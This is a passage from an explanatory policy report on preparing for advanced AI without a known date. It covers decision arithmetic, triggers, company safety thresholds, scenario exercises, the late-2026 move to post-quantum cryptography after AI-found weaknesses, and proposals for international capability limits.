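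In the example, if the chance of arrival is 10 per cent, the expected loss from doing nothing is 10 units. Preparation reduces this to 8, which is 1 for the preparation itself plus 10 per cent of the remaining loss of 70. If preparing also raises the chance of arrival to 15 per cent, the total becomes 11.5, which is worse than doing nothing. Preparation stops being worthwhile once it raises the chance to just under 13 per cent. A public programme to build powerful AI "before our rivals do" could easily raise it beyond that, whereas a plan for paying unemployment benefits quickly would hardly affect the date.

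### Plans that can change

Sarma and colleagues recommend plans that are flexible enough to let people pursue different aims as conditions change, adaptive enough to let them respond to unexpected developments, and robust enough to survive shocks. They consider flexibility and adaptiveness especially important because time may be short. For example, hiring experts who can test any AI system is a more flexible investment for a ministry than buying equipment to test this year's chatbots.

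The timing of a response should depend on its purpose. Security agencies should act when a dangerous capability first appears in a laboratory, since it could be too late by the time the capability reaches a product. Support for research should continue regardless of forecasts, because it takes years to train scientists and build computing centres. Governments can adjust help for workers to the job losses they observe, provided they have already passed the laws and set aside the money.

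A plan also needs triggers, which are indicator levels, agreed in advance, at which people review the plan or act. RAND gives two examples: an AI system completing a software project of several weeks by itself, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would require planners to reconsider any policy that assumes a long wait.

Sarma and colleagues warn against turning such triggers into tripwires that set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that were meant to stay difficult for years, but none of these achievements alone changed policy dramatically. The right threshold is hard to choose years ahead, people disagree about what crossing it means, and the best response depends on circumstances they could not foresee.

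The case for a tripwire is that people under pressure find reasons to delay. An official can postpone a review, or hold one and change nothing. A sensible compromise is to leave the response undecided but commit in advance to a review, specify who will conduct it and how soon, and require a public explanation if nothing changes.

Even good triggers may not leave enough time to prepare. When RAND wrote its report in early 2026, some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years, and much of what the report recommends takes longer than that.

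### Companies' safety thresholds

The leading AI companies have set their own thresholds at which they promise stronger safeguards. The thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research matter most here, and the companies define them differently.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 set its highest threshold at a superhuman AI research scientist, or at progress five times as fast as in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI committed to halting further development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's threshold covers expected as well as observed acceleration. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met this threshold. It based this judgement on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones.

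A threshold based on expectations can give earlier warning, but outsiders can't easily check a company's private forecast. One based on a sustained record is easier to check but may give warning too late. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled would fall far short of OpenAI's fivefold standard, although the two measures are not strictly comparable.

A threshold also matters only if crossing it obliges the company to do something. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, so it was not obliged to pause on its own when it met the threshold in November. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety that month called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the dropped commitments, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

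A serious argument for the withdrawal is that a company that pauses alone may lose its lead to a rival with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework also allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection. But a promise that depends on competitors' restraint is weakest under intense competition, when people would most want it kept. Anthropic's threshold now looks more like one of RAND's triggers for reassessment than a tripwire.

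### How scenario exercises work

*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents a set of five scenarios that includes discontinuities. The scenarios are based on two questions: whether automated research makes AI advance quickly or progress levels off, and whether one developer dominates or several compete. Each scenario has two endings and a list of its assumptions. Policymakers are meant to consider how a proposed policy would play out in every scenario.

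The table does this for three policies and two of the stories. In "Plateau", AI reaches technical limits and becomes a useful but narrow tool. In "Take-off", AI systems take over AI research and surpass people.

| Policy | Plateau | Take-off |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining displaced workers | Useful, because firms take years to adopt AI | Weak, because machines may be able to do many of the new jobs within a year |
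| Screening all orders for synthetic DNA | A modest cost for little visible benefit | Could block the attack in the story, which relies on a laboratory that does not screen |
| Better defences against hacking | Useful in both endings, and badly needed in one | Essential |

On this evidence, a government unsure which story is closer to the truth should start with computer security and DNA screening, and should not rely on retraining alone.

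Some of the details can already be checked against events. In "Plateau", progress levels off by late 2026, which did not happen. In "Take-off", AI has doubled the pace of improvement in methods at the leading American laboratories by mid-2026 but raised the overall pace by only half. METR's autumn estimate for Anthropic was somewhat higher. The resemblance to "Take-off" is only weak evidence for the method, because a set of very different stories is likely to include one that resembles what happens.

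A story can also be persuasive just because it is vivid. Kokotajlo and a colleague, Asya Bergal, tried to reduce this problem with a program that generates random futures. The user estimates the probability of each of many developments, such as a global catastrophe or a sharp fall in energy prices, and the program uses these estimates to generate a future. Users can generate one five-year period, revise their estimates based on what happened in it, and then generate the next. Kokotajlo found some of the results so wild that he thought the original probabilities must have been too high. The generator ignores links between events, so users have to correct for those themselves.

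In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) argues for role-play because readers of a written scenario never have to deal with an opponent who changes plans. In a typical exercise, separate groups play rival governments and companies. A facilitator describes the situation, each group chooses what to do, and the facilitator works out the combined result and moves the date forward. A group playing a government might announce strict safety rules and then see a company move its laboratory abroad.

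Avin compares role-play with novels, surveys, expert studies and trend extrapolation. None is best at everything. Surveys record what people believe but not why, and novelists have to entertain. Role-play can draw on all of these and bring experts and officials together, but it needs a skilled facilitator, and players who know too little can derail it. This argument comes from a supporter of role-play, since Avin later helped develop such a game, *Intelligence Rising*.

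There is little evidence that any of these exercises improves decisions. Shell is the usual example, but one success is little guide to the companies whose scenarios misled them. Derbyshire reports that there are as many as 23 techniques for developing scenarios and argues that researchers still need to find out which ones work. For now, the best reason to run an exercise is that it is cheap and can expose practical gaps, such as two agencies each assuming that the other would take charge.

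### Cryptography: a defence built for a different break

In December 2026 AI caused a break for which people had already prepared, though they had expected something else to cause it.

Much of the encryption on the internet relies on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. Anyone can multiply 53 by 61 to get 3,233, but finding the two factors of 3,233 takes longer, and no published method can do it in a useful time for suitable numbers hundreds of digits long. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could factor such numbers quickly by using quantum physics to take shortcuts through the calculation, though nobody knew when anyone would be able to build one.

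The Canadian researcher Michele Mosca proposed a rule for preparing without knowing that date. If data must stay secret for x years and the switch to new encryption takes y years, a machine that can break the current encryption will do harm if it arrives in less than x + y years. For example, suppose a file must stay secret for ten years and the organisation holding it needs five years to switch. The file is already in danger from a machine 14 years away, because a spy can copy the encrypted file during the switch and read it later. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in December that adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

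In 2016, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers for replacements that would resist quantum computers. It released the first three "post-quantum" standards on 13 August 2024, according to Mondaq's *migrating from traditional algorithms to post quantum cryptography*. American policy at first aimed to remove most of the risk by 2035. In June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to move their most valuable systems to post-quantum cryptography for certain uses by 2030 or 2031, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026).

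The first break came from AI rather than a quantum computer. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the American government first and did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. According to the news site Bloomingbit, the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. The new standards, designed to resist quantum computers, also protect against these weaknesses because they rely on different mathematics.

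Both companies then brought forward their own switch, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems. On 2 December, the NSA had already urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up immediately. Investors sold Bitcoin, but American and British officials saw no immediate and widespread threat.

Britain kept its existing dates. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to complete their highest-priority work by 1 January 2031 and allows until 2035 for the rest. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery valid but broadly within the scenarios the centre had been contemplating. He added that 70 per cent of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. Whitehouse had an obvious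 reason to reassure people, and the remaining 30 per cent may include systems that are hard to update. Still, the discovery worked as a trigger should, because both the Americans and the British reviewed their plans, though they reached different decisions.

The preparation succeeded partly by luck, because the new mathematics could also have been weak. On 30 November Anthropic had published separate research on lattices, the many-dimensional grids of points behind two of the new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. According to the Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*, an unreleased version of Claude had found a new way for a quantum computer to attack some of the problems underlying them. Anthropic was now somewhat less confident in those problems over the long run.

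The attack is nowhere near practical. In ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, IBM cryptographer Vadim Lyubashevsky said that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the weakest versions of the two standards. For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Organisations that stopped switching because of this research would keep older systems that are much easier to attack.

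The experts mainly advised making encryption easy to replace, which they call cryptographic agility. The NSA asked the owners of sensitive systems to list every place they use encryption and to leave spare memory and processing power for later changes, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. Owners may have to replace equipment that can't be updated. Some cryptographers also recommend hybrid schemes, in which an attacker has to break two systems. If each system independently had a 5 per cent chance of failing in a decade, the chance of both failing would be 0.25 per cent. The true figure would be higher, because an AI model that could break one might also be good at breaking the other.

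This is the best recent example of preparing without a date, but it also shows how slowly people adopt a preparation once it is available. The standards had been available for more than two years, yet even the two AI companies had planned to take several more years to finish switching. The world was also fortunate that those who found the weaknesses disclosed them, because a hostile government would have kept them secret.

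### Preparing together

An organisation that switches to stronger encryption protects itself, even if nobody else does. Many preparations for intelligent computers lack this advantage. In the break-even example, suppose the company that prepares would suffer only 2 of the 100 units of loss. Even if the event were certain, preparing would save the company only 0.6 units and cost it 1, while society as a whole would save 30. Companies therefore need rules or agreements to make them prepare as much as everyone else would want.

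On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). A year is very little time to negotiate a treaty, but AI can improve a lot in that time. At the recent pace, the best models would gain about 14 points on Epoch's index, slightly more than the gap between Claude Opus 4.5, which failed most of FrontierMath's hardest problems, and Claude Fable 5, which solved most of them.

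Smaller groups can agree faster, but they usually agree to less. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Even without a treaty, a warning from one laboratory could still help the others.

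On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a stricter plan, in which laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. They suggested perplexity as a yardstick, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

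Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each word that actually comes next a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model might average one in three, for a perplexity of 3. Perplexity takes little computation to calculate, and it has no pass mark that could make a small improvement look like a large one.

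Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit based on perplexity would also push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. A model can become much better at writing software or running experiments this way without becoming much better at predicting text, so a company could stay under the limit while building the systems it was meant to slow.

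Kaplan's objection to using perplexity alone is convincing, though his company, Anthropic, competes with OpenAI and would be subject to whatever measure was chosen. The objection doesn't refute the larger proposal, because several private tests, written and regularly replaced by people outside the laboratories, would be harder to game. Somebody would still have to decide what to do about a company or country that refused to take them.
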